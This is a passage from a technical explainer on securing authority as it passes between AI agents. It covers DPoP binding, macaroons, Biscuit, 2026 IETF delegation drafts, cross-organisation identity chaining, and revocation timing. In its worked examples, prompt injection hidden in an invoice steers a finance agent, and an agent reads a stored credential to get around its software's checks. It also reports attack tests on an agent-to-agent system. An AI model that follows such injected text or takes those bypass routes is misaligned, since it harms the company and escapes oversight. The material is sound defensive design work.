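A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The finance agent could rightfully hold its token, and the record could correctly show that the assistant gave it the job, but the token might still permit approvals of up to €50,000.

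### Binding a token to its holder

Holder binding ties a token to a secret key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key. One standard method for OAuth tokens is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) define in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The agent has a pair of keys, a private one that it never sends to anyone and a public one that it can share. For the finance agent, the method works as follows:

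1. When the agent requests a token, it attaches a short signed message called a proof, which contains its public key.
2. The authorization server puts a hash of that public key in the token. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing the data changes the hash.
3. For every request to the accounting system, the agent signs a new proof. This contains the method and address of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
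4. The accounting system verifies the signature, compares the proof with the request and the token it received, and confirms that the proof is recent.
5. It also confirms that the public key in the proof matches the hash in the token.

A thief who copied the token from a log could sign a proof only with a different key, so the request would fail at step 5. A thief who also copied a proof could send another request to the same address while the proof still counts as recent, which should be seconds or minutes. The accounting system can prevent this by recording the identifier of each proof it accepts and rejecting repeats. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible when several servers share an address but keep separate records.

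Holder binding also makes it harder to skip issuing a new credential at a handoff. If the assistant forwarded its own token, the finance agent couldn't use it without the assistant's private key. Fett and colleagues recommend binding over audience restriction as a defence against a malicious system that reuses the tokens it receives. They consider binding simpler and more robust, and describe audience restriction as "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". But binding does not stop the rightful holder from using a token at every system that accepts it. A misled assistant with a bound token for both mail and accounting could still carry its privileges from one to the other, so the practice needs both binding and audience restriction.

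DPoP leaves several other gaps. The proof covers the address of a request but not its contents, so someone who could alter the request in transit might change the amount without invalidating the proof. Encrypting the connection normally prevents this. An attacker who can run code inside the agent's software can have new proofs signed while the agent is online, even if the key is stored in protected hardware. Prompt injection requires even less access, because a misled agent signs the harmful requests itself.

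Proofs can also be prepared in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a work computer, dates them in the future and uses them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. A receiving system can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain an unpredictable value that the system recently supplied. An older system that does not support DPoP would probably ignore the key hash and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, so Dana's company would get the full benefit only after upgrading every system that accepts its tokens.

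### A history that nobody has to enforce

Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors in the nested `act` fields produced by token exchange as information only, even though the fields seem to show who passed the authority on. The accounting system would therefore make the same decision if the entry for the assistant in Dana's approval token were false, and ordinary use would not reveal the error.

The authorization server also writes this list alone. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, a proposal to the IETF, that the delegating agent leaves no cryptographic evidence of its own. If the company later checked whether the assistant had really passed on the job, it would have only the authorization server's record. The list also omits the limits at each step, so a final scope of `approval.record` looks the same whether the assistant passed on that permission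 or only permission to read the invoice.

An authorization server can follow RFC 8693 and still create a misleading history, because the standard does not require it to check that the subject token and the actor token come from the same job. Someone who had Dana's token from one job and an agent's token from another could combine them in a single exchange, and the resulting token would show a delegation that never happened. The `may_act` field reduces the risk by restricting who may act for Dana, but an agent allowed to act for her in one job could still appear in the record of another.

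*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and validating the list of actors across several exchanges. Its six profiles differ partly in how much of the list they disclose. One discloses the full list, another a subset and another only the current actor. A full list could reveal to a receiving system which agents the company uses internally. Even a complete and truthful list would not show whether the authority had grown.

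### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

The scopes of an ordinary bearer token are fixed when it is issued. According to *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another proposal to the IETF, such tokens give a receiving system no built-in way to verify that authority shrank over several handoffs. A different kind of token lets its holder add restrictions that later holders cannot remove.

The best-known example is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons*. It consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (called caveats in the paper) and a keyed hash, which is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, usually with the HMAC algorithm. Someone without the key can neither compute the code for a new message nor work out the key from existing codes.

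Suppose the accounting system issues the finance agent a macaroon for recording approvals, and the finance agent wants a helper agent to record the one for Dana's invoice. The finance agent adds two restrictions:

```
h0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon-58")
h1 = HMAC(h0, "invoice = 4471")
h2 = HMAC(h1, "amount <= 1200 EUR")
```

1. The accounting system computes *h0* from the identifier and its own secret key, *K*. It gives the identifier and *h0* to the finance agent but keeps *K*.
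2. The finance agent uses *h0* as the key to hash the first restriction, which produces *h1*.
3. It then uses *h1* as the key to hash the second restriction, which produces *h2*.
4. The helper receives the identifier, the text of both restrictions and *h2*. It does not receive *h0* or *h1*.
5. The helper sends all of this to the accounting system with its request. The accounting system starts from *K*, recomputes the three hashes and compares its own *h2* with the one it received.
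6. If they match, the accounting system checks that the request concerns invoice 4471 and does not exceed €1,200.

To remove the limit on the amount, the helper would have to present a macaroon that ends with the first restriction and its correct hash, *h1*. The helper has only *h2*, and it cannot work backwards from *h2* to *h1*, the key that produced it. It cannot change the limit to €9,000 either, because computing the new hash also requires *h1* as the key. The helper can add a third restriction by using *h2* as the key, but a looser one such as "amount <= 9000 EUR" would not raise the limit, because the accounting system requires every restriction to hold.

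The protection depends on keeping the earlier hashes secret. The finance agent still has *h0*, and a helper that found it in a shared log could use the original macaroon without either restriction. A macaroon is also a bearer token by default, so anyone who has it can use it, but its issuer or a later holder can add a restriction that requires the user to prove they hold a key or to connect from a particular network address.

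Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation to be third-party restrictions, which require fresh evidence from another service. The finance agent could add one that requires the company's login service to confirm that Dana's account is still active. The helper would obtain the confirmation, itself a small macaroon, and would have to tie it to the macaroon for this request before presenting both together. Without that tie, a fake accounting system that received the confirmation could reuse it elsewhere.

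Macaroons are fast. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, while creating an RSA signature, a common public-key signature, took 458. Their Python prototype added a restriction in about 55 microseconds and verified a macaroon in 96. They acknowledge that efficiency and ease of adoption are the only real advantages macaroons have over some older public-key designs.

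The design that makes macaroons fast also limits who can verify them. Only a service with *K* can recompute the hashes, and anyone with *K* can also create macaroons without restrictions. If the budget and ledger services inside Dana's accounting system each had to verify the approval, both would need *K*, and an intruder in either one could authorise any approval.

Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes a token format that avoids this with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The issuer signs the first block with its private key, and each signature also covers a public key for the next block. According to the project's text on RustRepo, the token includes the last private key so that whoever holds the token can add another block.

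When the finance agent adds a block that limits the token to €1,200, it creates a new key pair and signs both the limit and the new public key with the private key it received. It then gives the helper the longer token and only the new private key. The helper can't remove the block without the earlier private key, which it never had. The finance agent could also seal the token so that nobody can add another block. To do this, it would sign the whole token with the last private key and send the signature instead of the key.

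| | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| What a later holder needs to add a restriction | The last keyed hash | The last private key |
| What a receiving system needs to verify the token | The issuer's secret key | The issuer's public key |
| Could that system create an unrestricted token? | Yes | No |

Both formats can only reduce the authority a token already has, so neither can turn permission to read mail into permission to approve an invoice. For that handoff, Dana's company would still need a separate token from the accounting system, or a first token that already included approval rights.

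### The 2026 proposals for delegation chains

In 2026, several engineers submitted Internet-Drafts to the IETF proposing ways to add verifiable narrowing to OAuth. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after six months unless their authors replace them.

Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta have the authorization server add a record at each handoff. The record identifies the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time, and can include the scope and a detailed policy. The authorization server signs every record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. With both signatures, a compromised authorization server could not invent a delegation by the assistant, and the assistant could not later deny a delegation it had made.

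The accounting system would verify the authorization server's signature on each record and confirm that the agent that received authority in one record is the agent that passed it on in the next. It would also check that the scope never grew, but the scope in each record is optional. If the authorization server leaves it out, the accounting system can read only the final token's scope and must rely on the authorization server to have compared the scopes correctly.

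The draft would also let the authorization server pause an exchange and ask the user for consent. It recommends this for financial transactions, so Dana might have to confirm the payment before the finance agent received its token. Each record typically takes up 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five handoffs could produce 5 kB of records, while many web servers limit all of a request's headers to 8 kB.

Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, puts the evidence in the tokens themselves, so that an enforcement point can check a chain without contacting the authorization server. Each token states its permissions, expiry time and position in the chain, and each one after the first contains a hash of its parent, the token before it. The enforcement point refuses the request if any of these eight checks fails:

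1. Every signature is valid, and a trusted issuer signed the first token.
2. Each later token contains the correct hash of its parent.
3. The positions are consecutive, and the chain is no longer than the first token allows.
4. Each token's permissions fit within its parent's.
5. No token has expired, and none lasts longer than its parent.
6. The sender proves, using DPoP, that it holds the key for the last token.
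7. No token appears on a stored list of revoked tokens.
8. The last token permits the requested action.

The hash in check 2 stops an attacker from presenting a broader token as the parent of a valid one. Check 4 relies on fixed rules for comparing limits. If the assistant's token had a maximum of €1,200 and the finance agent's token had none, the chain would fail, because the draft treats a missing limit as unlimited. An enforcement point also has to refuse any action that depends on a type of limit it doesn't recognise. These rules settle the comparison problem that Rich Authorization Requests left to each system, but only for permissions written in the draft's own format.

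The eight checks require a trusted issuer to have signed the first token but do not specify whose key must have signed each later one. An intruder who had seen the assistant's token could compute its hash, write a child token with the same permissions, and bind it to their own key, unless the enforcement point also required the parent token's holder to have signed the child.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) similarly lets a token's holder derive a narrower one offline. Each token lists the tools an agent may call and the permitted arguments, such as an invoice number and an amount. An enforcement point needs only the original issuer's key to verify the chain of tokens. In a message to the IETF's OAuth group, Niyikiza contrasts this with token exchange, in which the authorization server takes part in every exchange. *An Attenuated Delegation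 Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain in a separate header of the web request and requires the receiver to check every link, not just the last.

| Draft | What each step records | What the receiving system checks | Version | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Both agents, the time and optionally the scope | Signatures, an unbroken path and no growth in scope | June 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
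| Prasad and colleagues | The actors | The path of actors | June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Niyikiza | Permitted tools and arguments | The whole chain, back to the issuer's key | June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Hassan | Scope, conditions and expiry | Narrowing at every link | September 2026 | 6 March 2027 |
| Asor | Permissions, expiry, position and the parent's hash | The eight points above | September 2026 | 7 March 2027 |

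None of the five is a standard. All are individual submissions to the IETF, whose page for the draft by Liu and colleagues lists no stream, which means that no part of the organisation has taken it on. Asor intends to merge that design with Niyikiza's, so a company that adopted either format now would probably have to change it later.

### Testing inherited authority over A2A

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), tested how well an agent can verify authority that has passed through other agents. For *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, they built a small A2A system for medical reimbursements. A reimbursement client starts a claim, a patient agent sets out what the claim permits, a hospital agent validates it, and an insurance agent decides. The insurance agent receives its request from the hospital agent,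 but the authority for that request comes from the patient agent.

The researchers compared four configurations, each of which added a protection to the one before:

| Configuration | Protection added | Median processing time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Caller context | Signed information about the current sender | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| Inherited authority | Protected record of the permitted claim and the path | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
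| Signed request | New signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The record of inherited authority contains a hash of the claim's details (such as the maximum amount, the beneficiary and the treatment), the list of agents, an expiry time and a number that the insurance agent accepts only once. The signed request has a separate single-use number. The system needs both numbers because the hospital agent could otherwise sign a new request that reused an authorisation the insurer had already accepted. In Dana's case, the same weakness could lead to a second payment of one invoice.

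Donno and colleagues tried 15 attacks, including impersonating a sender, changing the amount, adding an unauthorised agent to the path and replaying old messages. The system rejected 14. In the attack that succeeded, they added permission to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient agent passed to the hospital agent. The check on the path confirmed the order of the agents and the final destination, but never compared one scope with the next:

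path is valid ⇏ scope(*i* + 1) ⊆ scope(*i*)

The crossed arrow means "does not imply". A valid path shows who passed the authority on, but not whether that authority shrank. The researchers tested this check on its own, so the result does not show that an outsider could defeat the whole system. An outsider would also have to get past the keyed hash that protects the record.

In a separate experiment, the hospital agent had the secret key for that hash. Every component that created or verified the records shared this key. The hospital agent changed the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the hash of the claim's details and added its own entry to the path. It then signed a new request with its own legitimate key, and the request passed every check, including the insurer's.

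A valid hash showed only that someone with the shared key had produced the record. Macaroons use the same kind of keyed hash, but the holder receives only the latest hash in the chain, which lets it add restrictions. The hospital agent instead received a key that let it rewrite the whole record. Donno and colleagues suggest preserving the originator's signature throughout the chain, having each agent sign its delegation, or using credentials that an intermediary can only narrow. If the patient agent had signed the €120 limit with a private key, the insurer could have verified the limit and the hospital agent could not have replaced it.

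The protections seem to add little overhead, at about 5 ms and 3.87 kB per request. But the tests ran on one computer and excluded network delays, and the slowest 5% of requests took more than 13 ms. The researchers also repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. They explain that this shows the checks behave consistently, but doesn't show how often they would catch other attacks.

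The experiment used synthetic health data and a fixed path that all four parties knew in advance, so the insurance agent could detect an extra participant by comparing the path with a known list. If Dana's finance agent chose a helper during the job, the accounting system would have no such list and would need another way to decide whether the helper belonged. The experiment could not show how often real agents widen a scope by mistake, or whether strict checks would block legitimate claims that took an unusual route.

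The researchers also left some practical problems untested. The system stored the numbers already used only in memory, so a restart erased them, and an authorisation that had not yet expired might then have worked again. They did not test two copies of a request arriving at once or several servers sharing the work. A large company's accounting system would probably have to handle both.

### Checking offline or asking the issuer

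An enforcement point that verifies a chain offline needs only the tokens, the issuer's public key and perhaps a stored list of revoked tokens. It avoids a network request for each check and keeps working if the authorization server fails. It can also verify work from many agents at once without overloading a central service.

The disadvantage is that the accounting system may still accept a token after someone has cancelled it. Suppose Dana withdraws her delegation at 10:07, when the finance agent has a token that expires at 10:10. If the accounting system fetches the revocation list at 10:05 and not again until 10:15, it will accept the token for another three minutes. If it checked every request with the authorization server, it could refuse the first one after 10:07.

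Liu and colleagues would require receiving systems to use at least one of three defences: tokens that last about 5 to 15 minutes, queries to the authorization server about each token in the chain, or revocation notices. They want cancelling the original authorisation to invalidate everything derived from it, but accept that querying at every step may be impractical for busy systems or across organisations. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes revocation that spreads down the chain in real time. Asor treats that online design and offline verification as two parts of one system, and would still require the enforcement point to verify the whole chain when a server is involved.

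Offline checks also cannot detect a problem that appears only when several tokens are compared. The finance agent could derive two tokens from a token for one approval of Dana's invoice and give them to two helpers. Both chains would pass all eight of Asor's checks, and making each token single-use would not help because the two tokens are different. Asor leaves it to the issuing infrastructure to limit how many tokens an agent derives. The accounting system could also prevent a double payment by recording that someone has already approved the invoice.

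Dana's company can use different methods for different operations. If the assistant can still search her mailbox for three minutes after she cancels its access, the harm is probably small, so a short-lived token and an offline check are enough. A payment may be impossible to recover, which justifies checking with the authorization server before each approval. A macaroon's third-party restriction can require this confirmation for approvals only. If the authorization server failed, the assistant could keep reading mail until its token expired, but it couldn't approve Dana's invoice until the server recovered.

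## Handoffs between organisations

The finance agent has recorded Dana's approval and now has to tell the bank to pay €1,200. None of the agent's tokens work there, because the bank accepts only tokens from its own authorization server. The company can't change the bank's policies or add Dana to its list of users.

The two organisations may also use the same permission name for different things. At the company, `payment.request` lets one agent ask another for a payment, while at the bank it might let an agent move money. Their logs are separate, so the bank can't look up who asked for the payment, and the company sees only the bank's replies.

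A company can avoid all this by giving its agent a fixed key to the bank account, but that key works until someone replaces it, and the bank learns nothing from it about Dana or the invoice. Okta (2026) reports that most agents reach company data through fixed keys, one-off OAuth approvals and custom integrations.

### Identity chaining

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get a new token from the other organisation instead. The method combines token exchange with RFC 7523, a standard that lets an authorization server issue a token based on a signed JWT from another issuer. This JWT is an authorization grant, so it can only be used to obtain a token.

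The company and the bank have to establish trust first. Typically, the bank stores the company's public key and decides what the company may vouch for. The payment then takes six steps:

1. The finance agent finds the address of the bank's authorization server, either from its own settings or from a description that the bank's payment service publishes.
2. It presents its current token to the company's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the bank's authorization server.
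3. The company's server checks its own policy, then signs and returns the grant. In the draft's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds.
4. The agent presents the grant to the bank's authorization server and can name the service it wants to reach.
5. The bank's server checks the signature and the audience and works out whom the request is for. If it can't identify that party, it must refuse. Otherwise it applies the bank's policy and issues a token of its own, which also lasts 60 seconds in the example.
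6. The agent sends the payment order to the bank's payment service with the bank's token attached.

The bank therefore keeps control of its own permissions. If its contract with the company caps payments at €10,000 a day, its authorization server can apply that cap even if the grant specifies a higher limit.

The grant's audience is the bank's authorization server, not its payment service. The draft allows several audiences but recommends one, because if a grant were addressed to two banks, a bank that received it could present it to the other.

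The grant is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it could also try to redeem it. The bank can reduce this risk by accepting each grant only once and requiring the agent to prove its identity at step 4. A thief who steals an ordinary company token could exchange it at step 2 and so move from the company's systems to the bank's. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend that the company's server check whether the agent presenting a token is entitled to use it, but they accept that some installations will lack this check.

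In a variation, the company's authorization server presents the grant at step 4 in the agent's place. The bank's server still checks the grant and issues the token, which the company's server passes to the agent. This suits a bank that doesn't want to manage the identities of its customers' agents. The company's server can include the agent's public key in the grant, so the bank can bind its token to a private key that only the agent holds.

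### What the bank learns about Dana

Both authorization servers may add, change or remove facts as the request passes through them. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a user who is "johndoe" in one organisation and "doe.john" in the other. In another of their examples, a financial institution tells a payment gateway a customer's $10,000 transaction limit, but not that the customer has a premium account, which the gateway doesn't need to know.

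Dana's company might treat the facts about her request as follows:

| Fact | Inside the company | What the bank receives |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the request is for | Dana | The company's customer number |
| Who is acting | The finance agent, after a request from the assistant | The identifier that the bank assigned to the finance agent |
| What the agent may do | Pay invoice 4471 | Make one payment of €1,200 to the supplier's account |
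| Approval limits | €5,000 for Dana, €50,000 for the finance role | Nothing |
| Dana's other permissions | Reading her mailbox | Nothing |
| Reference for the job | Entries in several logs | The grant's unique identifier |

Replacing Dana with the company changes who the grant identifies. This fits here because the authority to pay belongs to the company and the bank has no record of Dana. If a bank wanted a named person behind every payment, it would have to register Dana first, and the grant would then have to identify her.

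Withholding Dana's limit protects internal information, but the bank then can't check the payment against it. If the company's authorization server mistakenly issued a grant for €8,000, the bank would see a valid request from a customer allowed to spend that much. The bank can enforce the amount in the grant and its own caps, but it has to rely on the company to keep the payment within Dana's authority. If both organisations log the grant's identifier, an investigator with access to both sets of logs can later trace the payment back to Dana's request.

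The draft requires the authorization servers to verify that the requested scopes carry no more privilege than the token the agent presented, a check that ordinary token exchange omits. But it defines no format for the facts passed between organisations and requires only that both sides agree on what they mean, so the company and the bank still have to agree which internal permission corresponds to a bank payment. Liu and colleagues offer their signed delegation records as one possible format, which would give the bank more information about the company's agents than the table does.

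Another proposal covers transaction tokens, which carry the details of a request among a company's internal services. In *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, DeCock (2026) explains that an internal service would exchange its transaction token for a grant, and the authorization server would first remove the internal details. The transaction token would never leave the company.

### Approval by the company's identity provider

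Many companies rent software from several suppliers and let employees log in to all of it through one identity provider. Suppose Dana's company rents its accounting system from one supplier, and the finance agent is part of another supplier's application. Dana would normally have to approve the link between the two on a consent screen. The identity provider would have no record of this approval, although it logs her in to both.

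Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, adapt identity chaining so that the identity provider approves such links. The method is also known as Cross App Access. It works as follows:

1. Dana logs in to the finance application, which receives a signed statement from the identity provider about who she is.
2. The application exchanges that statement for a grant addressed to the accounting supplier's authorization server. The identity provider issues the grant only if an administrator's policy allows this application to act for Dana there, and it may allow less than the application requested.
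3. The application identifies itself to the accounting supplier's authorization server and presents the grant. That server checks that the grant names this application, applies its own policy and issues a token.

Dana sees no consent screen, and the accounting supplier still decides what its token permits. The identity provider has to keep track of two sets of names, because the finance application and Dana may each have one identifier at the identity provider and another at the accounting supplier. Each grant works at only one authorization server, so if the accounting system needed a third supplier's service, someone would have to obtain another grant.

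The method specifies little about agents. An application may send a token identifying the actor, but the draft does not specify how the identity provider should check it or whether the actor should appear in the grant. If the grant omits the actor, the accounting supplier learns that the finance application is acting for Dana, but not that an assistant asked it to. Parecki and colleagues also warn future designers that an application could pair Dana's valid statement with an unrelated agent's token and so exaggerate that agent's authority. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that would carry evidence of the delegation chain into later exchanges without making the user log in again. The proposal is mainly for applications that share an identity provider.

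Companies can already use the basic method, although the IETF hasn't finished standardising it. The IETF lists the draft by Parecki and colleagues as a working group document, and the draft's May 2026 version was set to expire on 22 November. In June, the Model Context Protocol maintainers declared an extension based on the draft stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code were among the first clients. In August, Okta added Cross App Access to its standard login product, which has more than 20,000 customers, at no extra charge.

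This moves the decision from Dana to an administrator. The administrator can apply one policy to everyone and keep one record of it, and employees no longer click through repeated consent screens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, access can also follow an employee's roles and groups as they change. But a grant based on Dana's role may be much wider than her current job requires. The grant can include the detailed fields of a Rich Authorization Request, so the finance application could ask for access to a single invoice, but the draft doesn't require the application to do so.

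The method would work for the bank only if the bank trusted the company's identity provider to log in its customers. A bank is less likely to agree to this than an accounting supplier whose customers already log in that way.

### Proving which software is running

At step 4 of identity chaining, the bank may want proof that it is dealing with the company's finance agent and not another program that has copied the grant. A stored password is weak proof because a thief could copy that too. Workload identity instead gives a running program or service, usually called a workload, a credential based on where and how it is running.

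Under SPIFFE, the finance agent might have the identifier `spiffe://company.example/finance-agent`. In a typical installation, it would obtain its proof as follows:

1. The agent asks a small service on its own server for an identity.
2. That service examines the agent from outside, for instance by checking which operating-system account it runs under and which software package it started from.
3. If the results match a rule that the company has registered, the company's issuer signs a short-lived certificate or JWT containing the identifier.
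4. The agent presents this to the bank, which verifies it with the company's public key.

The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is developing standards for using such identities when a request passes through several systems. One of its formats, the workload identity token, is bound to a key that the program holds.

The signature proves to the bank that the company's issuer vouched for the program. The bank can't repeat step 2 because it has no access to the company's servers. An intruder who controlled the server could make another program look like the finance agent, and one who stole the issuer's signing key could skip the examination. The credential would pass the bank's check in both cases. The bank also needs a reliable way to get the company's public key. Liu and colleagues, whose delegation records can use SPIFFE identifiers, require a receiver that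 can't find a trusted key for an agent to treat the agent's signature as unverifiable.

Special hardware can sign a measurement of the software it has loaded, which would give the bank evidence that depends less on the company's administrators. This evidence would not show that the agent was acting properly, because a finance agent misled by hidden text in the supplier's invoice would still be the right program on the right server. Workload identity therefore complements the grant, which specifies what the company has authorised the program to do.

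### When Dana cancels after the bank has issued its token

Suppose Dana discovers that the invoice is fraudulent and cancels the job just after the bank has issued its token. The company's authorization server can refuse further grants, but it can't cancel the bank's token. A finance agent that is working properly will stop if it receives the cancellation. An agent misled by a prompt injection, or a thief who has copied the token, could still use it.

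If nobody tells the bank, the token works until it expires. The longest possible exposure depends on whether the bank lets the agent use the same grant again:

- With a single-use grant, it is the lifetime of the token.
- With a reusable grant, it is the lifetime of the grant plus the lifetime of the token.

In the identity chaining draft's example, the grant and the token each last 60 seconds. If the company issues a reusable grant at 10:07:00 and Dana cancels a few seconds later, someone could present the grant again at 10:07:59 and receive a token that works until 10:08:59, just under two minutes after the grant was issued.

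Parecki and colleagues use much longer lifetimes in their example, with a five-minute grant and a 24-hour token. They expect applications to reuse an unexpired grant, so the exposure could reach 24 hours and five minutes. These lifetimes are not recommended settings, but they show that a short-lived grant provides little protection if the receiving organisation issues a long-lived token.

Both drafts advise the receiving side not to issue refresh tokens. A refresh token from the bank would let the agent keep obtaining access after Dana had logged out or the company had withdrawn its permission. Without one, the agent has to return to the company for a new grant, which the company can refuse.

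Introspection, in which the payment service checks with the bank's authorization server whether a token is still valid, doesn't solve the problem, because the bank's server has a record only of cancellations reported to it. To detect Dana's cancellation, the bank would have to query the company's server before each payment. This would reduce the exposure to the length of one query, but the bank would depend on that server being available and would need a separate connection to every customer.

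In a third approach, the company sends the bank a signal. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard for sharing security events between organisations. It defines eight types of event, including the end of a login session and a change to a credential. The sender can push events to the receiver, or the receiver can collect them at intervals. If the bank collected them every 30 seconds and acted at once, the exposure would be about 30 seconds.

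The table compares the longest exposure under each method for the two sets of lifetimes. The bank is assumed to accept each grant only once, except in the second row.

| Method | 60-second grant and 60-second token | 5-minute grant and 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 1 minute | 24 hours |
| Expiry alone, with a reusable grant | 2 minutes | 24 hours 5 minutes |
| Introspection at the bank, with no notice from the company | 1 minute | 24 hours |
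| Query to the company before each payment | Length of one query | Length of one query |
| Signals that the bank collects every 30 seconds | About 30 seconds | About 30 seconds |

Signals make a large difference with a 24-hour token but save only half a minute with a 60-second one. Short lifetimes are still worth having, because expiry is the only limit if a signal fails to arrive. Signals may also be too coarse for Dana if she needs to cancel one payment and keep working, since ending her session would interrupt her. The company and the bank might have to agree on their own event for cancelling a single payment.

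Even if the exposure lasts only a minute, a misled agent could send the €1,200 in the first second. A token for one payment to one account limits the loss to that sum but doesn't prevent it. Requiring approval just before the money moves may protect payments better. DeCock describes an early draft in which the receiving system answers a request with a signed description of the operation and refuses to proceed without approval. The agent can't change the description without invalidating the signature. An authorization server then obtains approval from the right person and issues a token for that operation only. If Dana had the final say, she could decline the payment, but if she had already approved it, the token's lifetime would matter again.

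Okta, which uses the Drift theft as its example, regards revocation between organisations as a missing protocol and not merely a slow process.

### Whether existing standards are enough

South concluded in an October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation that OAuth may be inadequate when agents cross trust domains, work while the user is away or serve several people at once. South also found that chains of agents had no clear mechanism for narrowing scope, and warned that suppliers might each build their own identity systems for agents, which would force developers to write a separate integration for each.

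Others reply that the necessary parts exist and only need combining. DeCock writes that crossing between organisations is not necessarily a new problem, though agents have made it more common and more urgent. Identity chaining supports this view because it joins two published standards, and DeCock notes that developers can already build it with his company's identity software, Duende IdentityServer.

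Events in 2026 have strengthened the part of the reply about moving a request between organisations. The IETF's steering group approved the identity chaining draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, which by August was waiting for final editing before publication as a Proposed Standard. The spread of Cross App Access shows that large suppliers will adopt a shared method, at least where customers already use one identity provider.

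Okta describes Cross App Access more cautiously, as a solution for a single trust domain, and calls access between organisations an open problem for the industry. Parecki and colleagues place the identity provider and the accounting supplier in separate trust domains. This is mostly because they define a domain differently. Okta counts all the applications that rely on one identity provider as one domain, while Parecki and colleagues count each side that issues its own tokens as a separate domain. Dana's company and its bank are separate under either definition, and Cross App Access doesn't help them unless the bank trusts the company's identity provider.

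South's concerns about meaning and cancellation still apply. Identity chaining can deliver a permission to the bank, but the two sides have to agree on what it allows, and the current draft of Cross App Access doesn't settle how to identify the agent. Revocation has advanced more slowly. The main CAEP standard appeared in 2025 but left many choices to developers, so two organisations could both adopt it and still be unable to exchange signals. A profile that narrows those choices was in public review until 25 September 2026, with a vote due by 10 October. DeCock cites one count that engineers have proposed more than 70 individual drafts to the OAuth working group, which makes South's warning about incompatible systems more credible.

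Combining existing parts is therefore a reasonable plan for Dana's company and its bank. They already have a contract, and their staff can exchange keys, agree on permissions and set token lifetimes before the first payment. An agent that finds an unfamiliar supplier in the middle of a job has none of these arrangements. Identity chaining doesn't create them, because the supplier's authorization server must already trust the company's before it will accept a grant.

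## Where the limits are enforced, and what deployed systems do

Permissions are of little use if a misled agent can bypass the component that enforces them. Dana's company could check the finance agent's requests in four places: the instructions to the agent's model, the ordinary software that runs the model, a gateway or credential broker between the agent and other systems, or the accounting system itself.

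### Four places for the check

Suppose hidden text in the supplier's invoice tells the finance agent to change the supplier's account number, a change the company doesn't want its agents to make.

| Where the rule is | What would stop the change | What a misled finance agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The model's own compliance | Anything its credentials permit, including the change |
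| The agent's own software | Code that refuses the tool call | Reach the accounting system another way, if it can run commands or read a stored credential |
| Gateway or credential broker | A separate service that blocks the request or issues no token for it | Make any request the service allows, and use any system it can reach directly |
| Accounting system | A check of the token and the operation | Make any request the token allows, and misuse other systems |

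An instruction such as "never change supplier details" is worth including because it is easy to add and prevents some ordinary mistakes. But NIST considers guardrails that rely only on the model insufficient for the security problems that agents create.

The agent's own software can check each tool call against a fixed list before running it, and no argument from the model can change the result. However, the same software often stores the credential, and many agents can run commands on the computer they use. A finance agent that can do this might read the credential from a file and call the accounting system directly, bypassing the check. NIST reports that keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. It also warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages anymore, and use them to gain privileges. For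 agents on an employee's own computer, it recommends hardening the software around the model or running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach.

AWS's *Design principles*, guidance for developers of agents, includes the rule that "the agent itself is not a trust boundary". Other components should therefore not assume that a request is safe because it came from the company's own agent. A gateway applies this rule by checking requests in a separate service, where an intruder who controls the agent can't edit the rules. A credential broker stores credentials and either uses them for the agent or exchanges them for narrower ones. One product can serve as both gateway and broker. The protection works only if the agent has no other route to the systems behind it. If the finance agent can connect directly to the accounting system with a credential that works there,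 it can bypass the gateway.

The accounting system is the last place where anything can stop the change, and every route to the supplier's record goes through it. It also has current information that a gateway may lack, such as whether someone has already approved the invoice. In its own design, the payments company Block has the receiving service decide whether to allow a request, based on whose authority the request uses, which software is acting and what that software may do. But a company can't always add such checks to a rented or old system.

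Dana's company should therefore enforce limits in several of these places. Surapani and colleagues trace a denied tool call from the person's instruction to the audit record and show that the outcome depends on where the limit is enforced. If each place keeps its own rules, those rules may diverge over time. AuthZEN, a specification that NIST recommends looking at, gives systems a standard way to query an outside decision service, so the gateway and the accounting system could use the same rules.

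### An invoice request through a broker

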